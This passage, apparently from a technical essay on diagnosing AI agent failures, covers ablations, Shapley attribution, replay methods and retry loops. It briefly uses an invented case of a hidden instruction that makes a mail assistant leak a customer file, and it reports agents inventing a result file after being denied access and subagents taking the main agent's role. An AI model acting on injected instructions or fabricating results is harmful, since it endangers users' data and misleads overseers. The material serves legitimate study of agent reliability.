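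Nemotron 30B seems to have needed the planning component to keep it from stopping early. Without the component, 68.6% of the model's runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 27.8% when the component was present. A simple reminder not to stop before making an edit might have had the same effect, and testing one would show whether the plan itself mattered.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, separated the effect of a plan's content from the effect of adding text. Agents handled simulated customer-service requests with either a plan written in advance or a sham plan of the same word count, made by shuffling words from the company's policy. Over 265 matched pairs, the real plan raised success by 7.2 percentage points (90% confidence interval 1.2 to 13.4). The gain was about 13 points on the more complex tasks and 2 on the simpler ones. Agents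 did about as well with the sham plan as with no plan, so the extra words did no obvious harm.

The result depends on which models are included, because leaving out either DeepSeek Flash or Qwen makes the interval include zero. It is also unclear whether the plans' author had seen the solutions. If so, the plans may have given away part of the answer. An agent that fails with its own plan but succeeds with one written without seeing the solution probably has a planning problem. If it fails with both, it may be unable to follow a plan, or it may have some other problem.

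Starace compared a bare loop with two scaffolds that plan explicitly. Writing a complete plan before acting did not help on tasks that involve reading files, though Starace had predicted it would. The scaffolds with planning recovered from mistakes more often on the harder questions, while making fewer tool calls.

Some stopping rules can be tested without running the agent again. Zhou and colleagues applied 17 time limits to finished runs, none longer than the original limit of about two and a half hours. They counted a correct answer as a failure if it arrived too late. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, a shorter limit preserved at least 99% of the accuracy. Few correct answers arrived near the original limit, so a longer limit would probably have made few more runs succeed. This method doesn't work if the agent knows its deadline, since the agent might have worked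 differently with less time.

An ablation's findings also depend on which outcome it measures. Zhang, Xu and Chen tested a final check that reads the end of the conversation and decides whether to accept the result. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs and 16 of 92 successful ones, which cut the share of runs wrongly accepted as complete from 57% to 21%. The check runs after the agent has finished and can't repair anything, so an ablation that measured only task success would have shown no benefit from it.

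### What else a removal changes

Removing a tool usually removes its description from the prompt as well. The agent then has fewer options and more room in its context, and either change could affect the failure rate. Jarmak notes the same problem with removing a skill. In Fan and colleagues' study, "no planning" meant removing the planning instructions, the reminders, the plan that the scaffold repeated on every turn and the tool for updating it. Their command-line setting also lacked a rule that the agent must read a file before editing it, as well as automatic checks of each edit. Fan and colleagues therefore describe their results as the effects of these whole packages.

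Liu's tool block included the command for submitting a final answer, which agents without the block therefore lacked. Some of the benefit attributed to tools came from being able to submit an answer. Giving every agent the command and varying only the search tools would be a fairer comparison.

Removing a component also shortens the prompt. Replacing it with neutral text of the same length, like the sham plan, can control for this if the text replaces only the component being tested. Liu also tried meaningless padding, and scores fell from about 20 to about 3 out of 100. But Liu's agents typically scored that low without the tool block, so the padding had probably replaced the tools too. Adding padding to an agent that kept its tools would better test whether length alone does harm.

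Instead of removing a tool, an integrator can leave its description in the prompt and have the tool return an error. This keeps the prompt the same length, but the agent may waste steps trying to use the broken tool. If both methods give similar results, neither the shorter prompt nor the wasted steps are likely to explain them.

### Removing one component or adding one

Two common ways to test a set of components are leave-one-out, which removes each component in turn from the full scaffold, and add-one-in, which adds each one in turn to a minimal scaffold. Leave-one-out is the natural choice for an existing product, because it estimates what the product would lose without each component. Add-one-in estimates what a component can do without the others.

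Liu tested all 32 combinations of the five prompt blocks, so both methods can be applied to the same data. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions that require facts from several sources. They measure the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100. A positive number means the component improved the score.

| Component | Added to the bare agent | Contribution to the full agent | Shapley value |
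|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +23.7 | +18.3 | +17.7 |
| Structured reasoning | +5.2 | +6.8 | +2.8 |
| Reflection | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Memory | +2.8 | −4.4 | −1.6 |
| Planning | −3.7 | −0.3 | −2.9 |

Memory seems to help the bare agent and hurt the full one, but each of these 32 scores comes from a single round of 100 questions. An integrator relying on them would keep or reject memory depending on which agent they started with. When Liu repeated some of the combinations with ten random seeds, the full agent averaged 17.7 with memory and 17.0 without it, so memory no longer appeared to hurt it. If adding and removing a component give conflicting results, the component may interact with others, but showing this takes enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

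Liu's results also suggest that component effects are smaller in more capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.6 with only the tool block and 39.8 with all five blocks.

A third design adds components one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. *OpenVLHarness* started with no tools, then added tools and then memory. The gain measured at each step depends on the order, because if two components do the same job, the whole gain is attributed to whichever is added first.

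### When two safeguards do the same job

Suppose the integrator has given the mail assistant two safeguards. The send tool accepts only approved recipients, and a separate check blocks customer files from leaving the company. In tests with the hidden instruction, the assistant leaks the file at these (invented) rates:

| | File check on | File check off |
|---|---|---|
| Approved recipients only | 0% | 0% |
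| Any recipient | 0% | 40% |

In a leave-one-out test, removing either safeguard changes nothing, so both look useless. An integrator who therefore deleted both would raise the leak rate to 40%. An add-one-in test makes each safeguard look fully effective, because either one prevents every leak when added to an unprotected assistant.

Fan and colleagues removed planning and the specialised tools separately but never together, so their experiment can't show whether one makes up for the loss of the other. Removing components in pairs would reveal this.

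### Shapley values

The Shapley values that Sharma used to divide a loss between faults can also divide credit between components, by averaging over every order in which the components could be added. For a set $N$ of $n$ components, let $v(S)$ be the performance of an agent with only the components in $S$. The value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

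The term in brackets is the improvement from adding $i$ to the components already present. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly those components come before $i$.

For the two safeguards, $A$ and $B$, let $v$ be the reduction in the leak rate. Then $v(\varnothing) = 0$ and $v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = v(\{A,B\}) = 40$ percentage points. In half of the orders $A$ comes first and prevents all the leaks, and in the other half it comes second and adds nothing:

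$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(40 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40 - 40) = 20$$

By symmetry $\phi_B$ is also 20, so each safeguard gets half of the credit. This is more sensible than calling both useless.

As with Sharma's faults, equal shares don't reveal whether the integrator needs both safeguards, because each would also get 20 if neither worked without the other. A separate interaction term distinguishes the two situations:

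$$I_{AB} = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

It is −40 when either safeguard alone is enough and +40 when both are necessary. Anyone who reports Shapley values should therefore also publish the results for each combination.

Exact values require testing every combination of components, or $2^n$ configurations. Five components need 32 and ten need 1,024. At 385 runs per configuration, the number given earlier for distinguishing a 50% failure rate from 60%, ten components would take about 394,000 runs. Leave-one-out needs only 11 configurations, or about 4,200 runs. Removing every pair as well brings the total to 56 configurations and about 21,600 runs, which is enough to detect cases where either of two components compensates for the loss of the other.

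Random variation in the model's replies complicates the calculation. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to parts of a prompt, compares two solutions. Storing one reply for each combination of prompt parts guarantees the method's formal properties but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several replies gives more stable values, but they may not add up exactly to the total effect.

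A Shapley value also depends on what replaces the missing component. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to agents with four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Llama 3 8B ran all four by default, and the researchers replaced it with a test model in each of the 16 possible combinations of modules, without deleting any module. Their values therefore measure how much better the test model performs each role than Llama does. A planning value of zero would mean that the two models contribute equally as planners, even if the agent could not work without a plan.

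## Finding the responsible step in a single failed run

Swaps and ablations take many runs, but an integrator looking into a customer's complaint often has only one failed run and its trace. The usual approach is to look for the step where the run went wrong, but several steps normally qualify because one mistake tends to produce others. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing how errors spread, one agent in a team retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count goes into the answer at step 19. The wrong answer only becomes visible at step 19, but both DeFA and the human annotators attributed the failure to the comparison at step 16.

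### Two definitions of the responsible step

Most researchers look for the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails:

$$t_{\text{decisive}} = \min\{t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ leads to success}\}$$

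$$t_{\text{no return}} = \min\{t : \text{every continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}$$

Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to invite a client to a meeting on the day the client proposed. The run fails if the client receives an invitation for the wrong day.

1. The model fetches the client's email, which proposes Tuesday.
2. The model writes "Thursday" in its notes.
3. The model finds a free hour on Thursday.
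4. The scaffold asks the model to check its notes against the email, and the model approves them.
5. The model sends the client an invitation for Thursday.

The decisive step is step 2, because writing "Tuesday" there would have led to the right invitation. The point of no return is step 5, since the model could still have caught the mistake until the email went out. Chen and colleagues' annotators would probably choose step 4 because, under their rules, a checker is at fault if it misses an error it was responsible for catching. That rule is a little looser than their formal definition.

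The decisive step comes at or before the point of no return, because some continuation would still have succeeded just before that point, and a better choice there would have saved the run. The distance between the two is the time the agent had to recover. In this run, an integrator could try to prevent the misreading at step 2 or add a stricter check before step 5.

Both definitions need some judgement in practice. A language model nearly always has a tiny chance of saving a run, so "every continuation fails" has to mean something like "fewer than 5% succeed". "Correction" needs a limit too, because an investigator could rescue almost any run by pasting the finished answer into step 1. DeFA therefore checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at the step being examined.

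### Asking a model to read the trace

Reading long traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. This work started with Who&When (2025), a benchmark of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and step in each failure. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

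One reason for the low scores is that Who&When's traces contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the dataset's 184 cases could not be reliably diagnosed from such logs. They collected 220 new failures from three systems and recorded the full inputs. Given these traces and a description of the system, a judge running on GPT-4o identified the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the description, its accuracy fell to 54% for components and 17% for steps.

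One of the three systems, SWE-agent, is a single agent, so the judge had to choose between components such as planning and tool use. The judge's accuracy was about the same, at 63.6% for the component and 29.6% for the step. In Magentic-One, another of the systems, the judge found 52% of the responsible steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o on Who&When in October 2026. On short traces, which average 9 steps, GPT-5.6 Terra did best, finding the right step 52.4% of the time. On long traces, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 39.3%. The percentages imply that there were only 28 long traces, so Opus 4.8 led the next-best models by a single trace. Naming the right agent was easier, and Claude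 Opus 5 did so in 82% of the long traces. These models are far better than those of 2025, but an integrator who accepts the step they name in a long trace will still usually be wrong.

Some apparent attribution errors may be mistakes in the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answers matched 53% of the certain labels and 7% of the uncertain ones.

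*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids disputed labels by planting the errors. Its pipeline exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, then injects one failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the location of the error is known, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

A high score can also come from patterns in the labels. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on some existing test suites. The same concern applies to a result from Zheng and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. On short traces, the classifier for Qwen 7B found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with at most 14.3% when Qwen 7B was asked directly. The researchers conclude that the models contain information about the failure that doesn't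 appear in their answers. That may well be true, but the classifiers learned from labelled traces and the prompted models did not, so the classifiers could also have learned where in a run the labelled steps tend to fall.

Models are better at the coarser question of whether the agent or the task was at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge that could run code and tests agreed with human annotators at 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The humans agreed with one another at 0.93. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's own failures to defects in the task. It makes sense to check the task first, because there is no point in searching for the agent's mistake if the task was impossible.

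### Replaying the run from a suspected step

When a person or model reads the record of a failed run and names the step responsible, that answer is a hypothesis. An investigator can test it by restoring the state from just before the step, changing what happened there and letting the agent continue. If the agent now usually succeeds, the change mattered.

Ma and colleagues did this with teams of agents. They split each failed run into its separate attempts at the task, had a model propose a mistake in each attempt, edited the plan or an instruction at that point, and reran the rest of the attempt three times. The edited attempts succeeded 18% to 28% of the time on general assistant tasks and 49% on maths problems.

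On the harder assistant tasks, 58% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the edited instruction was for a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this. It scrolled down one page and never reached the references it needed. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, the same kind of edit solved three previously inconclusive cases. The missing tool was a fault in the scaffold that no correction to the agent's plan could have made up for.

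When the agents carried out an edit but made little progress, Ma and colleagues counted the hypothesis as refuted. That conclusion is too strong if the run had two faults that were each enough to make it fail, because correcting only one would not help.

#### Success by luck

Canale and Soulis use a placebo to control for replays that succeed by chance. They replay the run with the agent's original action as well as with the replacement, and subtract one success rate from the other. If $s_{\text{new}}$ of $k$ continuations succeed with the replacement and $s_{\text{old}}$ of $k$ succeed with the original action, the score is

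$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}{k}$$

Canale and Soulis ran five continuations of each kind. The test set contains 62 failed runs in a simulated back office, with a median length of 59 steps. Thirteen models each chose one action to replace in each run. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Making a strong model intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so always choosing the last step is not a workable shortcut here.

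Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agents repeated, and the placebo replays used to select them succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. The placebo matters more for an ordinary failure that might not happen again. Even a large score only identifies a point where one action can save the run, which may come well after the run first went wrong.

#### Random continuations

Replay has a further problem when the investigator redraws a step instead of correcting it. Redrawing means letting the same model choose again from the same context. But all the later steps are then drawn again too. Take an invented three-step run that fails only if the model makes a bad choice at step 2, which it does half the time:

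| Step redrawn | What happens at step 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model chooses again | 50% |
| 2 | The model chooses again | 50% |
| 3 | The bad choice stays | 0% |

Step 1 looks as important as step 2, even though it doesn't affect the result. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids this by blaming the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome, which is step 2 here. But in the meeting example, this rule could pick the failed check at step 4 or the sending at step 5, because redrawing either step might still lead the agent to catch the mistake. The rule finds roughly the last step at which the run could still recover, so an integrator who wants the decisive step has to look at earlier steps. The rule also needs enough replays at each step to detect a small chance of recovery.

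#### Restoring the same state

These comparisons assume that the restored state matches the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* tested this on 24 saved states in a simulator whose tools sometimes fail at random. Five restored copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem. The snapshots hadn't stored the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Storing it removed every difference.

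Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar fault when they reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the original printed outputs, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the 26 additional runs had differed only in printed text, such as login expiry times. When they compared only databases and test results, the reset made a difference in just four runs. Differences in text could still matter when a live model continues the run, because the model might respond to them.

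Outside a simulator, an investigator can't unsend an email or undo a payment, so the trace has to show what really happened, which an ordinary transcript may not do. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that requests a support ticket. The ticket service creates the ticket, but the agent's process dies before saving the reply. The transcript may show only an unanswered request, and an investigator could easily conclude that the ticket was never created. Jarmak recommends recording the request, its outside effect and the saving of the result as separate events.

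### Did the model have adequate information?

Finding the right step doesn't settle whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. At step 2 of the meeting example, the model wrote down the wrong day. It may have misread the email, or the scaffold may have cut the sentence that gave the right day. Knowing the step without the reason can even be harmful. In *BenchTrace* (2026), a test of how well agents reflect on their failures, finding the right step without the correct diagnosis was associated with avoiding the failure less often.

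The next question is therefore whether the model decided wrongly from adequate information, or whether the information was missing, stale or altered. The investigator compares the context at the suspected step with the original email, file or tool result:

| What the context contained at step 2 | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The email in full, proposing Tuesday | The model, which misread it |
| The email without the sentence about Tuesday | The part of the scaffold that shortens the context |
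| An older email proposing Thursday, although the client had since changed the day | The tool or memory that supplied the older email, or the mailbox itself |
| A summary that says "Thursday" | Whatever wrote the summary |

If the model wrote the faulty summary earlier in the run, the investigator should go back to that step and ask the same question there. Otherwise, the investigator will blame the scaffold for correctly storing the model's mistake.

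The comparison requires a trace that includes the model's inputs, which is why Chen and colleagues recorded them. The comparison also leaves some doubt about whether the missing information would have made a difference. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a direct test in which the investigator replays only the decision in question, several times with the original context and several times with an edited one. Later steps don't run, so their randomness can't affect the result.

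If the model writes "Thursday" in 18 of 20 replays with the shortened email but in only 1 of 20 with the full email, the missing sentence explains the mistake. If it still writes "Thursday" 17 times with the full email, and does no better when given only the relevant sentence, the model is the more likely cause. The test covers a single decision, so it can't show whether the whole run would have succeeded.

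An agent can also have adequate information and still fail because it lacks the right tool. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a web-browsing agent identified the need to go to the bottom of the page but had no tool to get there. An investigator should also check whether the available tools allowed the right action, and whether the scaffold carried out the action the model proposed.

### Kimi's missing actions

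A defect that is plain to see in the trace may still have little to do with the failure. Zhang and colleagues, in their Shanghai study, examined why Kimi K2.7 did so badly on office work in two of the four scaffolds. They used a script to search for responses in which the model's reasoning stated an intention to act but the response contained neither a tool call nor any visible text. There were 400 runs in each scaffold:

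| Scaffold | Mean score | Runs that finished cleanly | Runs with a missing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.4 | 88.0% | 0% |
| DeepAgents | 58.7 | 53.3% | 0% |
| Codex | 12.0 | 100% | 6.8% |
| Pi | 11.9 | 99.3% | 40.5% |

The missing actions look like the obvious cause because they occurred only in the two low-scoring scaffolds, and in Pi no linked response from the model ever followed one. Anyone reading a few of Pi's traces would probably have found a missing action, called it the decisive step and blamed Pi for not asking the model to try again.

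But the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones in the same scaffold. If repairing every gap in Pi had only raised its affected runs to the level of the others, its mean score would have risen by about half a point, and Pi was 58 points behind OpenCode. Codex had a sixth as many affected runs as Pi and almost the same score.

This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the gaps may have fallen on easier tasks, where the agent would otherwise have scored much higher. Replaying the affected runs with the intended action filled in would show how much the gaps lowered the scores. It would not explain why Kimi also scored about 12 in the runs without gaps.

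## How retries and automatic continuation multiply one model error

When Kimi left out an action in Pi, it gave no further response. Other scaffolds retry automatically, which can save a run but can also turn one mistake into dozens. Forty bad actions in a trace are therefore not necessarily forty separate model failures.

### Five ways of trying again

| Mechanism | What happens again | What the model has in its context |
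|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed call | The scaffold sends the same tool call without consulting the model | Usually nothing about the failed attempts |
| Resampling the model | The model answers the same context again | The original context, without the discarded reply |
| Feeding the error back | The model proposes another action | The failed call and the error message |
| Continuing after a stop | The scaffold calls the model again after it has finished | The whole history, plus an instruction to carry on |
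| Starting a subagent | A new agent takes on part of the task | Only the assigned task, or a copy of the parent's history |

Repeating a call is a good response to a dropped connection, but it also repeats any mistake in the arguments. Resampling helps only if the model's replies vary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, describe how Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, resamples after an empty reply. (Their study of bug reports counted 33 retry loops among 255 bugs.)

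One of their cases shows why an integrator might want automatic continuation. Codex wrote that it was still working and would return results when it finished, but its turn had ended and no work followed. A scaffold that called the model again might have rescued that run. However, that scaffold would also restart an agent that had stopped for a good reason, such as a service refusing it access.

Subagents can start with very different contexts. In the coding agent Qwen Code, a forked subagent inherits the parent's history, system prompt and tool definitions, according to Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design*. This saves money because the server can reuse its work on the shared text. OpenAI's *Subagents* argues for keeping contexts separate because logs and command output can bury useful information in the main conversation.

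These mechanisms can also be nested. If a tool makes up to three attempts per call, the model gets three tries at each task, and a supervising agent starts up to three subagents in turn, one task can produce 27 requests. An integrator who checks each limit separately will not see this total.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a harmful action has a 2% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 50 attempts is

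$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Few runs would get that far, because a retry loop normally ends when the agent succeeds. Let $h$ be the chance that an attempt is harmful and $q$ the chance that it succeeds. All other attempts fail harmlessly and lead to a retry. With no retry limit, the chance of harm before success is

$$\frac{h}{h+q}$$

With $h$ at 2% and $q$ at 50%, this is about 4%. If $q$ is also 2%, the result rises to 50%. An agent that can't succeed at all will eventually do harm. Retries are therefore most dangerous on impossible tasks, such as fetching data that the agent has no permission to read.

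Attempts at the same task are rarely independent. An average harm rate of 2% per attempt could mean that the agent always does harm on 2% of tasks and never on the others. Fifty attempts at each task would then still cause harm on only 2% of tasks.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models a different kind of dependence, in which a failed attempt stays in the context and makes later attempts worse. If $p_0$ is the chance of success on the first attempt and $p_1$ the chance on each later one, the chance of success within $K$ attempts is

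$$p_0 + (1 - p_0)\,[\,1 - (1 - p_1)^{K-1}\,]$$

Yang applied this formula to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula matches the actual result if later attempts succeed only 11.3% of the time. Yang attributes this lower rate to the contaminated context.

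That is weak evidence for contamination, because a formula with one adjustable number can match almost any single result. The tasks left over after a first failure are also harder than average. USEagent, which started every retry with a fresh context, solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. Yang attributes this gap to task difficulty. But fitting the contamination formula to USEagent's results gives later attempts a success rate of about 7%, which would wrongly suggest severe contamination.

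### Do models repeat their own mistakes?

A better test keeps the task the same and varies how many errors are in the context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and asked them to look up a word on each turn and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. They scored each addition separately, so an earlier wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

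Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, an effect called self-conditioning. Larger models were still susceptible, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning gave less protection in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where models received a wrong solution to a problem and had to check it before writing their own. On ten competition maths problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 17.5%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%. Labelling the solution as wrong did not restore the lost accuracy.

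The two experiments gave different results for Qwen3, probably because they used the earlier errors differently. Sinha's reasoning models did not refer back to their previous answers, whereas Cheng's prompt made the models examine the failed solution. An agent that retries after an error message is more like Cheng's models.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes in a conversation rose from one to five. Nobody in these conversations pointed out the mistakes, so the result applies best to a scaffold that only tells the model to continue.

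When a tool call fails, the text of the call may do more damage than a badly worded error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Recording a failed call raised the probability that the model would choose it again, out of four possible calls, from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement still produced 83% of the effect. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect, but telling the model not to repeat the call did not help.

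Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry, but doing so produced the most repetition in Gumaan's tests. Gumaan's models always chose the most likely words, so the same context led to the same bad call. A clean context is more likely to help when the model's replies vary or when the original problem was temporary.

Accurate feedback can make later errors rarer. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) restored 319 saved states in which an agent had entered a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The models got 66% of the next few entries right when a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative but equally long. Ordinary error messages seldom give the correct value, so they will usually help less. Rewriting the history to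 show the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in the environment, lowered the share of correct entries from 50% to 44%.

### When another attempt helps

Some agents retry too little. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that when a temporary error made repeating the call the right response, five of six open models did so in at most 37% of cases. They added a note after the failed call that described the error and, where the software recognised its type, advised the model to retry, correct the call or stop. With the note, Qwen3-8B's success rate on temporary faults in ToolMaze, a benchmark of unreliable tools, rose from 3% to 43%.

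The notes also prevented useless retries. When a data service denied access to the coding agent Qwen Code without a note, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B, and in some runs it then invented a result file. With the note, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The averages are rough because there were only six tasks per model.

The way a scaffold presents an error can create a loop. After a permanent error, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped 95% of the time when it received the ordinary error message. When the researchers deleted the failed call from the history and added a note, it stopped only 2% of the time. It stopped every time when they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message. Someone who saw only the version with the deleted call would probably have blamed the model.

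These results only partly support the position paper by Zhang and colleagues, which treats the response to an error as a matter for the scaffold alone. The scaffold's arrangement greatly affected Llama, but most of the other models stopped correctly with either arrangement, so the response also depends on the model.

### A cycle of failed edits

In Gemini-CLI issue 5629, a user asked the agent to edit a file. The edit tool needs an exact copy of the text it will replace, but the model supplied text that did not match the file, so the tool found no occurrences and returned an error. The agent read the file again, proposed another edit with the same problem and failed again. According to Chen and colleagues, this continued until the agent reached its iteration limit or the user closed the session.

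The model copied the text wrongly and didn't correct it, even after reading the file. The scaffold allowed repeated attempts without requiring anything to change. A failed edit leaves the file unchanged, so the direct effect is wasted time and tokens, although the failed attempts also clutter the context for later work.

A rule against identical calls would catch only some of these loops, because the model can change a few characters and still make the same mistake. The trace may also undercount the attempts, because the tool may try several repairs before it reports a failure. *Add batch editing capabilities to Edit Tool*, a change to the tool's code, documents a multi-stage process for correcting inexact text.

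Loops without a limit seem uncommon. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 potential cases. Retries, tool calls and conversations between agents accounted for 47 of its findings. The scan doesn't show how often these weaknesses in code have caused trouble in use.

A retry limit won't stop a model from repeating itself within a single reply, but a length limit would help. For example, in a forum post titled *Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops*, a Google employee reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro would read a set of documents and then write the same sentences over and over until the employee killed the process. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked well with the same prompt and tools, which suggests a weakness in Gemini, though this is only an anecdote.

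### Subagents that create subagents

In Codex issue 13491, the main agent started a subagent with a copy of its history. The scaffold added an instruction for the subagent to treat the next user message as its task. The subagent did not follow it. Instead, it acted as if it were the main agent and tried to start subagents of its own.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex starts subagents only when a user explicitly asks for them. A subagent's copy of the parent's history can contain such a request, addressed to the parent. The model failed to follow the handoff message, but the scaffold had given it a context with conflicting parent and subagent roles, and a tool for acting as the parent.

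Recursive delegation can grow much faster than a simple retry loop. If each agent starts an average of $m$ subagents and the scaffold allows $d$ generations below the main agent, the expected number of agents is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^d$$

If each agent starts an average of $m = 3$ copies, the expected total, including the first agent, is 40 after three generations and 364 after five. Without a depth limit, the expected total is finite only if $m$ is below 1, and even $m = 0.9$ gives an expected total of ten. The agents' mistakes are also not independent, because each copy inherits the history that misled its parent.

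*Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints*, by Codex contributor jif-oai, describes a similar problem in which subagents inherit outdated or conflicting guidance. The change gives main agents and subagents separate instructions. This should make the mistake rarer, but only a depth limit enforced in code would guarantee a cap on the number of generations of subagents.

### A payment repeated after a timeout

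Suppose the mail assistant can also pay invoices, and a user approves a payment of €400. The payment service transfers the money, but its reply gets lost and the call times out. The scaffold retries failed calls up to three times. If every reply gets lost, the scaffold makes four payments totaling €1,600, even though the model correctly proposed only one.

In another version, the scaffold reports the timeout and the model proposes the payment again. The model is partly at fault if it could have checked whether the money had gone out. If the scaffold instead reported that the payment had failed, a second payment was a reasonable response to false information. False reports of failure also mislead strong models. In AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue after a database change had taken effect. The models completed 49% of tasks when the history contained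 the original confirmation and 38% when it contained a false message that nothing had changed.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated this kind of fault with tools that updated invoices and sent welcome messages. An agent told to retry without checking caused duplicate effects in 20% to 76% of runs, depending on the task and how often faults occurred. When the scaffold checked the outcome before retrying, duplicates occurred in 0% to 20% of runs. The study tested only one model, with 25 runs per condition.

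Checking can fail if the payment record takes time to appear, so the agent should wait after an inconclusive check. In a smaller comparison by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, agents that checked and never retried did about as well as agents that checked and retried if necessary.

An idempotency key gives stronger protection. This identifier lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once, provided the key stays the same across attempts. The researchers calculated theirs from the agent, the type of action, its details and the time period. With a key like that, a model that rewords the payment reference on its second attempt could get a new key and pay twice. An integrator can avoid this by creating one key when the user approves the payment and reusing it for every attempt.

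### Measuring the first error and its repetition separately

Two numbers can separate the original error from its repetitions. The first-error rate, $f$, is the share of runs in which the agent makes a particular error when retries, automatic continuation and subagents are off. The multiplication factor, $M$, is the average number of bad actions that result from one such error, including the original. If each run has at most one original error, the expected number of bad actions per run is $f \times M$.

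To estimate $f$, the investigator reruns the tasks with retries and automatic continuation disabled. These runs will be shorter, with fewer chances for error, so the investigator should also report errors per model call. A high $f$ does not by itself show that the model is at fault, so the next step is a swap or a test with a corrected context.

Estimating $M$ requires inserting the same error under different retry limits. The investigator restores a saved state in a simulator, adds the bad call and its result to the history, applies any effect the call had, and lets the agent continue with a limit of zero, two or ten retries. The investigator also runs the agent from the same state without the inserted error to estimate how many bad actions would have happened anyway.

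Suppose the model repeats the error with probability $r$ at each retry, and any other response ends the problem. With a limit of $L$ retries,

$$M = 1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^L = \frac{1 - r^{L+1}}{1 - r}$$

| Chance of repeating the error | No retries | 2 retries | 10 retries |
|---|---|---|---|
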